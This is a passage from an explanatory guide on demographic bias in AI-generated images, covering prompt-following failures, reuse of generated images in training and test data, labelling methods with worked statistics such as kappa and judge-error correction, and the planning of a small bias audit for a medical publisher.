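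The paper concludes that stories are more biased than photos, but part of the increase arises because a comic usually has to show who failed, while a photo of two people can leave that open. The share of neutral results fell from about 62% in photos to 18% in comics, so reversed stereotypes also became more common, rising from about 12% to 38%. Among the results that weren't neutral, 69% were stereotypical in photos but only 54% in comics. The published rates work out to 113 stereotypical and 109 reversed results in the English comics, compared with 124 and 91 in the Korean ones.

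The stories are better evidence of bias than these totals. When the truck driver failed to help, he looked confused or incompetent, whereas the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule. If a safeguard made each of them fail half the time, the driver would still get the less flattering explanation. In another example, a blind person needed practical help with everyday tasks, while a female nurse was emotionally dependent or relied on a man.

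The models sometimes added text that rejected a stereotype or gave the story a moral. One comic featured a person who eats vegetables "regardless of one's shape". Such text can make a story look fair while the clothes, postures and plot stay the same. A publisher turning its doctor pictures into a patient leaflet in comic form should check the plot as well as the cast.

### When the model doesn't follow the request

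We have assumed so far that the safeguard at least sets P(a) correctly, but sometimes it doesn't, because the image model doesn't follow the request. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) asked three open models for people with one of six skin tones, from pale to dark. The prompts also varied the hairstyle, clothes, lighting and background. Each model produced 200 images per skin tone, and people labelled the results.

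Skin tone matched the request in 61% of images from SDXL, 58% from Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo and 56% from FLUX.1-dev. Neighbouring tones are easy to confuse, so some of the mismatches are small. Others depended on unrelated parts of the prompt. FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin in 24.5% of the 200 images that called for it, but in 33 of 40 when the prompt also mentioned snow or night. If those 40 were among the 200, the rate for the other 160 was 10%. Braided hair tended to make the skin darker, even when the prompt specified pale skin.

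These models are older than the best current ones, which may follow such requests more closely. But even a moderate failure rate matters when another step also treats groups differently. In this invented example, the publisher writes 1,000 prompts, of which 20% request a particular group. The model generates the requested group for 70% of those prompts, and all the remaining images show other groups. A quality filter then keeps 60% of the group's images and 80% of the others, perhaps because it has learned narrow preferences, as some aesthetic filters have.

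| Step | Images of the group | Other images | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Generated images | 140 | 860 | 14% |
| Images kept by the filter | 84 | 688 | about 11% |

The group's share has almost halved, although the prompts met their target exactly. If these rates stayed the same, the publisher would have to request the group in about 36% of prompts to end up with 20%. A simpler solution is to set the quota for the images it keeps and keep generating until each group has enough.

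### What would count against the argument

The formula is true of any set of images, but the claim that safeguards leave P(rest | a) unchanged could be wrong. Researchers can test it by comparing how a model depicts each group with and without a safeguard.

Adding simple instructions to the prompt changes the depiction somewhat. In the POSE tests, an added instruction reduced the role-specific gap between men and women by 14% to 18%. When Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to their prompts for cars and sofas, the differences between groups fell by 31% on average. The instruction may account for only part of that drop, because they had picked some of the most extreme cases from their first test, and extreme results tend to be milder when a test is repeated.

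A new stereotype can also shrink the differences between groups. With the added instruction, GPT Image-1 made its cars for men and women much more alike, but mostly by drawing nearly the same car for everyone. Images within each group became about 10% more uniform for GPT Image-1 and 19% for Qwen-Image, but 5.5% more varied for Flux.2 Pro. The average change across the three models was not statistically significant, so the paper's warning that such instructions reduce variety applies only to some models.

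The strongest counterexample is a method that Chakraborty and colleagues developed to change the depiction directly. They found that a model determines most of an image's layout in the first 10% to 20% of the denoising steps. For a request such as "a woman working as a chef", their program makes two predictions at each early step, one for a woman and one for a man, and uses the average, then follows the requested prompt for the remaining steps. The image of the woman therefore starts from a layout that suits a chef of either sex.

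This removed 58% to 72% of the role-specific gap, and the requested sex still appeared in at least 95% of images. It required no retraining and took about 1.2 times as much computation. When the early steps followed only one sex instead of averaging the two predictions, that sex often persisted to the end, and the requested sex appeared in 76% to 82% of images.

The method has less effect on details that form later. Differences in expression and clothes fell by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap fell by 29% to 40%. The method also needs access to the individual generation steps, so the publisher would have to run an open model. Retraining the model instead helped only a little in Lu's test, where fine-tuning SDXL on images with carefully labelled skin tones raised its accuracy from 61% to 65%.

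The publisher can also change P(rest | a) through its prompts. It could list activities, such as stitching a wound or reading a scan, and use each one equally often for women and men. This should narrow the gap in what the doctors are doing, to the extent that the model follows the prompts. Someone would still have to check the images for differences the list doesn't cover, such as female surgeons who all look ten years younger than the men.

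## What happens when generated images are reused as training and test data

The medical publisher plans to release its 1,000 pictures, and others may then use them to train or test models. An unnoticed pattern in the pictures could shape a model trained on them or distort test results.

### A training set with 13.8 million generated images

Developers already mix generated images into training data on a large scale. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images for training text-to-image models. About 90 million are real pictures, mostly from the web. The models Z-Image, FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.2-klein-4B generated the other 13.8 million, or 13% of the total.

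Some of the prompts for these images came from an open prompt collection, and others started as captions that vision-language models had written for MONET's real images. A language model expanded both before an image model generated pictures from them. A real picture can therefore become a caption, then a longer prompt and then a new picture, and each step can drop or add details about the person shown.

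In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran a similar chain repeatedly. One model described a person's activity or emotion in up to 60 words, another drew a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeated until the results stopped changing much. The people tended to become younger, and in pictures of emotions they also looked like women more often. Nobody retrained either model, so going back and forth between pictures and words was enough to change who appeared. The effect in MONET may be smaller because its pictures go through the chain only once and most of its captions are long and detailed, whereas Dogan and colleagues told their model to ignore everything except the activity or emotion.

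Aubin and colleagues had a vision-language model label who and what appeared in a random sample of about 5 million images from MONET. Most contained no people. European and North American culture dominated. The people shown were mostly adults, with few children, teenagers or older people, and the sexes were roughly balanced. Skin tones clustered at levels 3 and 4 of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The model had to give the average skin tone in each picture, so a very pale person beside a very dark one would count as medium, which may explain part of the cluster.

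The published results, including the detailed ones in the appendix, combine real and generated images. Aubin and colleagues attribute the skews largely to the web sources. This is plausible because real images make up 87% of the dataset and web captions favour a few rich countries, but the combined results don't isolate the contribution of the generated images, which could differ considerably from the real ones. Wei and colleagues tested eight models, including FLUX.1-schnell, and all of them showed too many people under 40.

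If people appear equally often in both parts of the dataset, then

combined share = 0.87 × real share + 0.13 × generated share

Suppose women make up 50% of the people overall. The generated part could contain 80% women and the real part 46%, or the generated part 20% and the real part 54%. The audit would give the same result in both cases.

The difference matters because developers can change the proportions of the two parts when they train a model, so an audit of the whole dataset doesn't describe the mix the model is trained on. Aubin and colleagues trained their own image model on MONET, starting with 75% generated images and later reducing the share to 50% and then 30%. At 75%, the training mix would be 71% women with the first hypothetical dataset and 29% with the second.

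Separate results for generated images would be easy to produce, because MONET records the source of every image and a random sample of 5 million should include about 665,000 generated ones.

### What the diversity score measures

Aubin and colleagues also tested how the proportion of generated images in training data affects the resulting model. They replaced different shares of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with images from FLUX.2-klein-4B, then trained a new image model on each mixture.

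| Generated share of the training images | Diversity (higher is more varied) | FID (lower is closer to real photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 15.0 |

Diversity hardly changed until generated images had replaced all the real photographs in the training data. FID, a common measure of image quality, was best when 75% of the training images were generated and much worse at 100%. On these measures, keeping a quarter of the images real was enough to prevent the decline in diversity and quality.

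The diversity score compares pictures made from the same prompt. Each model drew ten pictures for each of 2,000 prompts, and a program called LPIPS estimated how different two pictures look. Ten pictures form 45 pairs, so the score for one prompt is

diversity = sum of the 45 differences ÷ 45

This formula doesn't depend on who the people in the images are. Images of ten male doctors in different rooms, lighting and poses could score higher than images of five women and five men in front of the same white wall. The share of women in a model's images could also fall from 40% to 10% while its score stayed at 0.59. The experiment is good evidence that mixed training data can preserve visual variety, but it doesn't test whether the model represents groups fairly.

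### Does training on generated images increase bias?

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, measured demographic bias after one round of reuse. They started with 2.8 million captioned web images and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the same captions. They trained a version of CLIP on each mixture and tested it on real photographs. In one test, the model ranked photographs by how well they matched a caption, and Chen and colleagues compared how often the correct photograph was in the top five for different groups of people.

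As the share of generated images rose, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of all the comparisons showed no clear trend. The result for age also depended on the measure, as the gap narrowed when measured by how closely the model grouped pictures of people of the same age.

They also trained two captioning models and checked whether a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from captions that didn't mention it. One model's captions revealed more about skin tone when it was trained on only generated images instead of only real ones, and its bias score rose from 1.1 to 3.1. The other model's score was 2.2 in both cases.

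Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why bias did not grow consistently. The web images were already very skewed, so replacing some with skewed generated images may have changed little. In a labelled sample from the same collection, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often blurred faces, which may have stopped the new models from learning some demographic patterns. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so models trained on their images may learn those patterns.

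The choice of prompts probably matters too. Chen and colleagues assumed that people who generate images describe them the way people caption photographs. But Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found that Stable Diffusion reproduced the gender balance of its training data much more closely when prompted with training captions than with short, neutral prompts. Chen and colleagues' experiment could therefore underestimate the effect of filling the web with pictures made from prompts like "a doctor at work".

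Repeated rounds of training on generated images add another risk, because one model's errors become part of the next model's training data. Image generators trained this way gradually lose quality or variety, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) examined the effect on groups of people. They trained sequences of generators and classifiers, with each model learning at least partly from its predecessor's output. On a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Some harms also appeared in initially unbiased datasets. Choosing training batches that represented each combination of attributes reduced the damage.

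Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, found no such consistent growth in bias over up to ten rounds. They kept the original images in the training data and added generated ones. Their groups were colours of digits and types of object, so the results may not carry over to people. With coloured digits, the main fairness measures changed little, even when the colours were unevenly distributed at the start. With small photographs of objects, two of the three main fairness measures improved in classifiers trained from scratch, but the accuracy of one classifier fell by up to 20%. The gap between groups can therefore shrink while a model gets worse overall. Classifiers pretrained on another image collection lost fairness more often.

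*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) offers a theory that could help reconcile these results. Bias stays limited if each model closely reproduces the bias in its training data and if enough human-labelled data remains. Here is a simple version of the idea. Suppose the real images show 60% men, and each model shows men 2 percentage points more often than its training data does. If m is the share of real images in every new training set, the share of men in the generated images eventually settles at

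60% + 2 points ÷ m

Suppose 60% of the people in a set of real images are men, and each new model generates a share of men 2 points higher than the share in its training data. If each round of training mixes these real images with the previous model's output, the share of men in the generated images settles at about 62% when 87% of the training images are real, as in MONET, and at 68% when 25% are real. With no real images, the share rises by 2 points every round until no women are left. Real models won't add the same error each time, but the example shows why a small error can be harmless when most training images are real and serious when few or none are.

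Ordinary quality measures may not reveal the problem. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text developed larger gaps between demographic groups while general performance measures stayed fairly stable or improved. Nobody has shown that this happens in image models, but a developer who chose the 75% mixture for its low FID would not know from that score how the mixture affects different groups.

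A model can also learn from scores for its own pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* describes training a face generator to score well with PickScore. The researchers generated 1,000 faces from the same random seeds before and after this training. Afterwards, the faces tended to look younger and more feminine, and many non-white faces had become white.

### When two groups differ in more than the people

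Generated images can also serve as test data, for example to fill gaps in a collection of photographs. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) uses the term "diversity-washing" in connection with synthetic data for facial recognition. A test set can look diverse and still give misleading results if the images of different groups also differ in other ways.

Suppose someone uses the publisher's pictures to test whether a vision-language model recognises women as doctors. As in the earlier invented example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are posing for the camera. The tested model pays no attention to sex. It recognises 90% of doctors who are working and 50% of those who are posing. Its results are

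women: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

men: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

The poses cause the gap of 24 percentage points in this set of pictures. If the tester compared only working doctors, both groups would score 90%. This is called confounding, because the effect of one difference gets mixed up with the effect of another. Confounding can also hide bias, for instance if the group a model treats worse happens to appear in clearer pictures.

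Clothes and backgrounds can have the same effect. Choi and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt changes objects even in pictures without people. Dogan and colleagues traced which parts of a picture influenced a tested model's answers and found that some answers rested on the background or the person's hair instead of the face or body.

### What VISTA controls

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, used generated images to test six vision-language models on 19 topics. Five of the topics were groups of people: Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White. For each topic, they made ten images with SDXL Turbo and wrote ten questions, such as "What kind of personality might this person have?" Each model answered every question about every image ten times, giving 1,000 answers per model for each topic.

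Within each group, they varied the person's sex, age and surroundings. The questions never mentioned the group. They checked all the images by hand and replaced about 15% because of visible errors or unclear content.

VISTA looks for models that consistently give unusual answers. For each image and question, it calculates

suspicion = consistency of the model's answers × difference from the other models' answers

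Both parts range from 0 to 1. All the models receive the same image, so differences between their answers can't be due to different pictures. Something in the image other than the person, such as the clothes or the room, could still have caused a difference. Of 11,400 combinations of model, image and question, 142 scored at least 0.6, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of those as genuine. The method can miss any bias that most of the models share.

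Liao and colleagues argue that, because the surroundings vary, a uniform response must come from the demographic group. But the score measures consistency over repeated answers to a single image, not across the ten images, so varying the surroundings doesn't rule out their influence. The average scores for the five groups also ranged only from 0.30 to 0.32, so no group stood out.

The models' refusal rates did differ between groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about the Asian people and 35.4% of those about the Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for the Asian group and 49.1% for the Middle Eastern group. These comparisons may be confounded, because the images were not matched across groups to differ only in the person's ethnicity. Each group also has only ten images, and asking 100 questions about each image doesn't make up for that. Replacing one image that a model never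 refuses to discuss with one that it always refuses would raise the group's rate by 10 points, so two unusual images could account for either gap.

Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ten real photographs per group from FairFace, a collection of labelled faces. The differences in refusal rates persisted, and the number of high-scoring cases fell from 73 to 66. The results are thus unlikely to have come from a quirk of SDXL Turbo or one unlucky choice of images. But the real photographs weren't matched either, so differences in clothing, expression or image quality could still contribute.

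A stricter test would use pairs of images that show the same scene and differ only in the person's group. Changing one word in the prompt and keeping the same starting noise is a sensible first step, but the tester still has to check that nothing else changed. When Chakraborty and colleagues made pairs of men and women this way, the women were posing more often than the men.

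## How people in generated images are labelled, and how the labels go wrong

To check that two pictures differ only in the person's group, someone has to label each person with the group they appear to belong to. All counts of women, Black people and young adults in generated datasets depend on such labels. A generated doctor has no real gender or ethnicity, so a label only records how a person perceives the picture or how a program classifies it.

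Researchers usually treat people's labels as correct and test programs against them, although people also disagree with one another.

### Five ways to label a picture

| Method | Procedure | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifier | Finds each face and puts it in a fixed category | Very low | Less accurate for some groups; skips hidden faces |
| Colour measurement | Averages the colour of the skin | Very low | Confuses lighting with skin colour |
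| Vision-language judge | Answers a written question about the picture | A small fee per picture | Overuses some categories; sometimes gives no answer |
| Crowd workers | Answer a similar question online | Pay for every label | Disagree about neighbouring categories |
| Members of the group shown | Explain what looks wrong to them | Pay, recruitment and long sessions | Few people; personal taste |

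*BAFIS* used YOLOv8 to find the faces in its pictures and a classifier, FairFace, to label each face by sex and ethnicity. It left out pictures with no visible face, a rule that would again remove many masked surgeons from the medical publisher's set.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, measured skin colour directly. A program picked out the skin in each portrait, averaged its colour and converted the result to three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The last two give the hue and the strength of the colour:

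hue = arctan(b* ÷ a*)

strength = √(a*² + b*²)

If a* is 12 and b* is 16, the hue is 53°, between red (0°) and yellow (90°), and the strength is 20.

This method can reveal differences that racial categories hide. Among people labelled Black, the average lightness was 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast. But shadows in an image lower the measured lightness, and bright light raises it. Mucher and colleagues asked for plain, front-facing portraits to limit such effects, but still list lighting as a source of error.

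To label skin tone, people and vision-language judges usually compare the skin with a printed scale. The older Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin, mostly white skin, reacts to the sun, and it represents darker skin poorly. The ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale covers a wider range. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that several researchers prefer skin tone to race because racial categories depend on the society and studies apply them inconsistently. It also reports that many studies confuse the two or make up their own categories.

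Even trained annotators find it hard to tell apart the ten steps of a skin-tone scale. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol with instructions to ignore race and lighting. In a check on 1,000 people, they chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

People from the group shown in the images can report problems that no category covers. In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea to use three models to generate pictures of an attractive East Asian woman. In individual sessions, the participants went through their 675 pictures and explained what seemed biased. The researchers sorted the comments into 18 kinds of bias, including heavy Western-style make-up, revealing clothes and a mixture of Chinese and Japanese dress. A classifier could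 have labelled all these women as East Asian without recording any of these biases.

Each participant received $8, for a total of $288, or about 43 cents per picture. The researchers' time for the sessions and the sorting probably cost far more. Some complaints also reflect the participants' tastes. Participants objected to tanned skin 15 times, and one rejected a face because it looked Thai. An audit that treated every such complaint as an error would push the pictures towards paler skin.

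### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label the same pictures will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what luck would produce. Suppose two people label 100 of the publisher's doctors:

| | Second person: woman | Second person: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: woman | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First person: man | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

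They agree on 85 doctors. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on 60% of the doctors (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75). Then

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is most useful for rare groups. If two people each label five doctors as dark-skinned in a set of 100 pictures, but never choose the same doctor, they still agree on 90% of the pictures. Kappa is then about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, so their labels for dark skin are unreliable.

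Mucher and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of race. Gemini had to assign each person pictured to exactly one category: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Two team members labelled 300 of the same pictures. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786 between the two team members and averaged 0.715 between Gemini and each of them. Both values are conventionally considered substantial agreement.

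Agreement was below those averages for the Hispanic category, where a version of kappa for more than two labellers was only 0.463. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for people whom the team saw as White, and the two team members also disagreed with each other. The study reports that Imagen 4 Fast shows too many Hispanic people when the prompt names an American place, but some of that excess could come from Gemini's labels.

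A high kappa also doesn't mean the labels are right. Two colleagues from the same university may agree because they share habits that a viewer in Brazil or India would not.

### Skin tone and family income in 2,500 portraits

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL, tested judges of skin tone before using one. The test used 1,515 photographs of 19 people whose skin tones span the Monk scale. Three vision-language models each labelled the whole set three times, given a picture of the scale and one photograph at a time. Sixty people, recruited mostly through posters with QR codes at a Munich university, labelled 108 photographs each.

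| Labeller | Average error, in steps | Exactly right | Right band | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best of the 60 people | 1.20 | 37% | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average of the 60 people | 1.46 | 26% | 59% | 0.34 |

The bands are light (1–3), fair (4–6) and dark (7–10), and kappa measures how well each labeller's bands agree with the official ones. Labelling a person 4 when the official label is 3 therefore counts as a full disagreement, while labelling a person 6 when the official label is 4 counts as agreement.

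GPT-5 mini beat the best human judge on every measure except exact matches, where it scored slightly lower, although the paper concludes that it won on all of them. The human judges were untrained volunteers, and annotators with a protocol and practice would be a fairer comparison. The photographs also show only 19 people, so a judge that did well on a few of them would gain many correct answers at once.

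GPT-4o mini gave no usable label in about 26% of its attempts, compared with about 2% for each of the other judges. The researchers excluded these cases, which would distort a count if the model refused to label some groups more often than others.

They then generated portraits for 210 occupations. Each prompt asked for an identity-card portrait of, for example, an accountant "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Each also came in a stricter version that added no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. With three image generators, that makes

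210 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 portraits

A few were unusable. (The paper reports 2,515 usable portraits, but the 15 it excluded would leave 2,505.) GPT-5 mini labelled the rest.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-5 Image Mini | Grok-2 Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tone, high income | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Average tone, low income | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Tones 1–5, high income | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Tones 1–5, low income | 84% | 60% | 65% |

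Words about a rich family made the skin lighter by about 1.5 steps on the skin-tone scale in the Gemini portraits, 1.6 in the GPT-5 portraits and 0.8 in the Grok portraits. Grok had the smallest effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.95 steps. The difference was somewhat smaller with the stricter prompts, but that reduction could be due to chance.

An average labelling error of 0.93 steps doesn't undermine this result by itself, because random errors largely cancel over about 420 portraits per income level for each generator. An error that depends on income would be more serious. If the poorer-looking people wore shabby clothes or stood in dim light, the judge might have given them darker labels for the same skin. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the judge on real photographs, not generated ones. People could check for this error by labelling a sample from both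 income levels with the clothes cropped out. Until then, the link with income is well supported but its exact size is uncertain.

The comparison between occupations is weaker. The ten lightest occupations averaged 3.36 and the ten darkest 5.25, but picking the extremes from 210 jobs, each with about 12 portraits, exaggerates the gap. Some jobs are also specific to a region. A "boda boda" is an East African motorcycle taxi, so darker skin for its rider may be accurate. Junior plumbers were among the lightest people in all three generators, so manual workers don't always look darker. The income comparison avoids these problems because both income groups have the same job titles.

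The researchers also noticed children shown at work, mostly in Grok's portraits and for job titles that included "helper". They found this by looking at the images, since skin tone labels don't record age.

### How labelling errors change a share

Even a good judge can give a misleading count of a small group. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with a trait whom the judge labels as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the judge labels as not having it. The judge's count combines correct labels with false ones:

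observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The "true" share here is the share that human labellers would find.

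Suppose a judge labels 12% of the publisher's 1,000 doctors as dark-skinned, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.80 = 8.75%

Of the 120 doctors given that label, about 74 are labelled correctly and 46 falsely. The judge mislabels only 5% of the lighter-skinned doctors, but there are enough of them to produce all 46 false labels. At these rates, the judge overstates the share of any group that truly makes up less than 25% of the doctors and understates the share of any group above 25%. If 60% of the doctors looked like women, a judge of sex with the same rates would label only 53% as women.

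The two rates come from a sample that people have also labelled, so they are uncertain when the sample is small. If the publisher estimated each rate from 100 pictures, the method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 14% for the corrected share, which includes the uncorrected 12%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most of the extra pictures the publisher has labelled should show lighter-skinned doctors.

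High accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, asked crowd workers to label the apparent sex of faces from Stable Diffusion, then labelled the same faces with CLIP. On real portraits, CLIP was right for 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the crowd found 18.6% women and CLIP found 20.3%, because a small fraction of the many men became women. The team's correction brought the figure to 18.7%. (The error rates in the paper would give 18.3%, so the team may have used slightly different ones.)

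A weaker classifier did much worse on faces from an older generator, labelling 53.2% of them as women where the crowd had labelled 64.2%. A publisher using that classifier could have reported a near-equal gender split for a set that was almost two-thirds women.

### Errors that differ between groups

Teo and colleagues warn that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than these measurement errors. But if the error rates stay the same before and after a change, they can't create an improvement:

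observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With rates of 0.85 and 0.95, a real improvement of 10 percentage points looks like 8, which understates the change but gets its direction right.

Error rates that differ between the sets are worse, because they can create a difference or reverse one. Suppose the publisher compares two image models, and dark-skinned people make up 25% of the doctors in the first model's images and 20% in the second's. The second model also tends to generate dimly lit rooms, so the judge mislabels more light-skinned people as dark-skinned, and the judge's specificity on that set falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

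| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 25% | 20% |
| Share the judge finds | 25% | 29% |
| After correcting both with the first model's rates | 25% | 30% |
| After correcting each with its own rates | 25% | 20% |

The judge puts the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction makes the error larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it also magnifies any mismatch in those rates. If the divisor is 0.2, an error of 1 point in the observed share becomes 5 points. In Fiedler's test with biology questions, a shared correction led to the better of two language models being ranked below the worse one with high confidence. The judges in that test graded text, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

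The remedy is to have people label a sample from each set the audit compares, but the extra work removes much of the saving that made an automatic judge attractive.

The same problem can arise within one set. Maurya and colleagues cite a 2018 audit that found commercial face-analysis programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. A program that mislabels many of these women as men would undercount them, even if its average accuracy were high.

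### When automatic scores and people disagree

*BAFIS* compared classifier-based bias scores with people's opinions. Visitors to a website saw up to four pictures from each of two models for the same job, then voted on which model did better on bias, image quality and match with the prompt. In a month, they cast 1,377 votes across 459 comparisons. A rating system like the one used in chess turned the votes into scores, with higher scores for the models people preferred.

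| Model, English prompts | White faces, by classifier | People's rating on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 1,061 |
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 1,050 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 1,033 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 954 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 902 |

DALL-E 3 had the best classifier-based scores for both sex and ethnicity. People also ranked it first overall and with German prompts, but they preferred Midjourney with English prompts. The paper treats this as a conflict between the two methods, but it is a very small one, because Midjourney's 11-point lead in English means winning about 52% of comparisons, and there were only 251 comparisons in English.

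FLUX.1-dev generated a nearly even split of men and women in some tests, but voters rated it second to last. The paper concludes that the direction of a gender skew made no significant difference to voters. The votes can't establish this, because people judged sex and ethnicity together and FLUX.1-dev generated mostly white faces. In the table, the two models with the most white faces have the lowest ratings, so voters may have noticed ethnicity more than sex.

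The two methods also measure different things. The scores measure distance from equal shares over hundreds of pictures, while the voters judged whether a handful of pictures fitted what society expects. Four faces are too few to estimate a model's share of women, so partial agreement is about the most one could expect. On image quality, the methods gave opposite results for DALL-E 3, which came first on a standard automatic measure and last with voters.

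### Why culture resists fixed labels

Sex and skin tone can be labelled from a short list of answers, but in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that cultural accuracy often can't. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between a thin description of a wink, which says that one eye closed, and a thick one, which explains what the wink meant. Most automatic tests are thin because they check which objects are present.

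The team, all from Google, worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote prompts about their own lives, commented on the resulting pictures alone, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Their judgements fell into five types:

| Type | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach |
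| Specificity | A sari comes from the wrong region of India |
| Coherence | Tamil clothes appear with Chinese lanterns at a Sinhalese festival |
| Connotation | Every man in Pakistan has a beard, which suggests a Western stereotype |

A fixed label works well for the first type, because there is only one Lotus Tower. The others depend on knowledge that participants often couldn't put into rules. Some could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe". The right answer also changes with time and place. One participant said that women in Punjabi villages no longer cover their heads, though her grandmother did. Another, from Kashmir, pointed out that including Muslims may count as diversity elsewhere, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. She wanted the images to include non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs.

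Discussion could change the standard by which participants judged the images. In Pakistan, one participant wanted more women in modern clothes, while another thought traditional dress represented most women better. The first then suggested that one picture in four could show a modern woman. A form with a box for "accurate" would have recorded two conflicting votes but not this proposal. Similar disagreements appeared when groups from eight countries rated Gemini's pictures.

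The main objection to thick evaluation is the time and work it takes. The workshops alone took about 148 hours of participants' time (37 × 4), and the researchers then had to transcribe, translate and analyse the recordings. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale and that their findings may not hold elsewhere. The method also produces no score that a publisher could use to check whether a new model is better than the old one. The study didn't test whether thick evaluations lead to better pictures.

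Workshops and vision-language judges can be used together. Once workshop participants have pointed out the beards, a judge can count them in 1,000 pictures. Other complaints are harder to check by counting. One Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, where she said women go to protest. A judge could detect the jewellery, but recognising the problem would also require knowing why the women were there.

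## Designing a small bias audit

Labelling takes time or money, so a small publisher may be able to check only a fraction of its pictures. Suppose the medical publisher has made a second set of 1,000 pictures, for a surgery textbook. It used the prompt "a surgeon at work" for 900 and "a surgeon at work in Turkey" for the other 100, and it can have people label only 100 of the 1,000. How much it learns depends largely on decisions it makes before labelling starts.

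### Writing the plan first

| Decision | The publisher's choice |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of the surgeons in the finished set look like women? |
| Reference | 16.9%, women's share of surgeons in the UK, where most readers will work |
| Tolerance | 10 percentage points either way, so 6.9% to 26.9% |
| Sample | 100 of the 1,000 pictures, chosen by a random number generator |
| Main attribute | Apparent sex: woman, man or unclear |
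| Second attribute | Is the surgeon working or posing? |
| Unclear pictures | Report how many there are, but leave them out of the percentage |
| Analysis | A 95% Wilson interval, compared with the tolerance |

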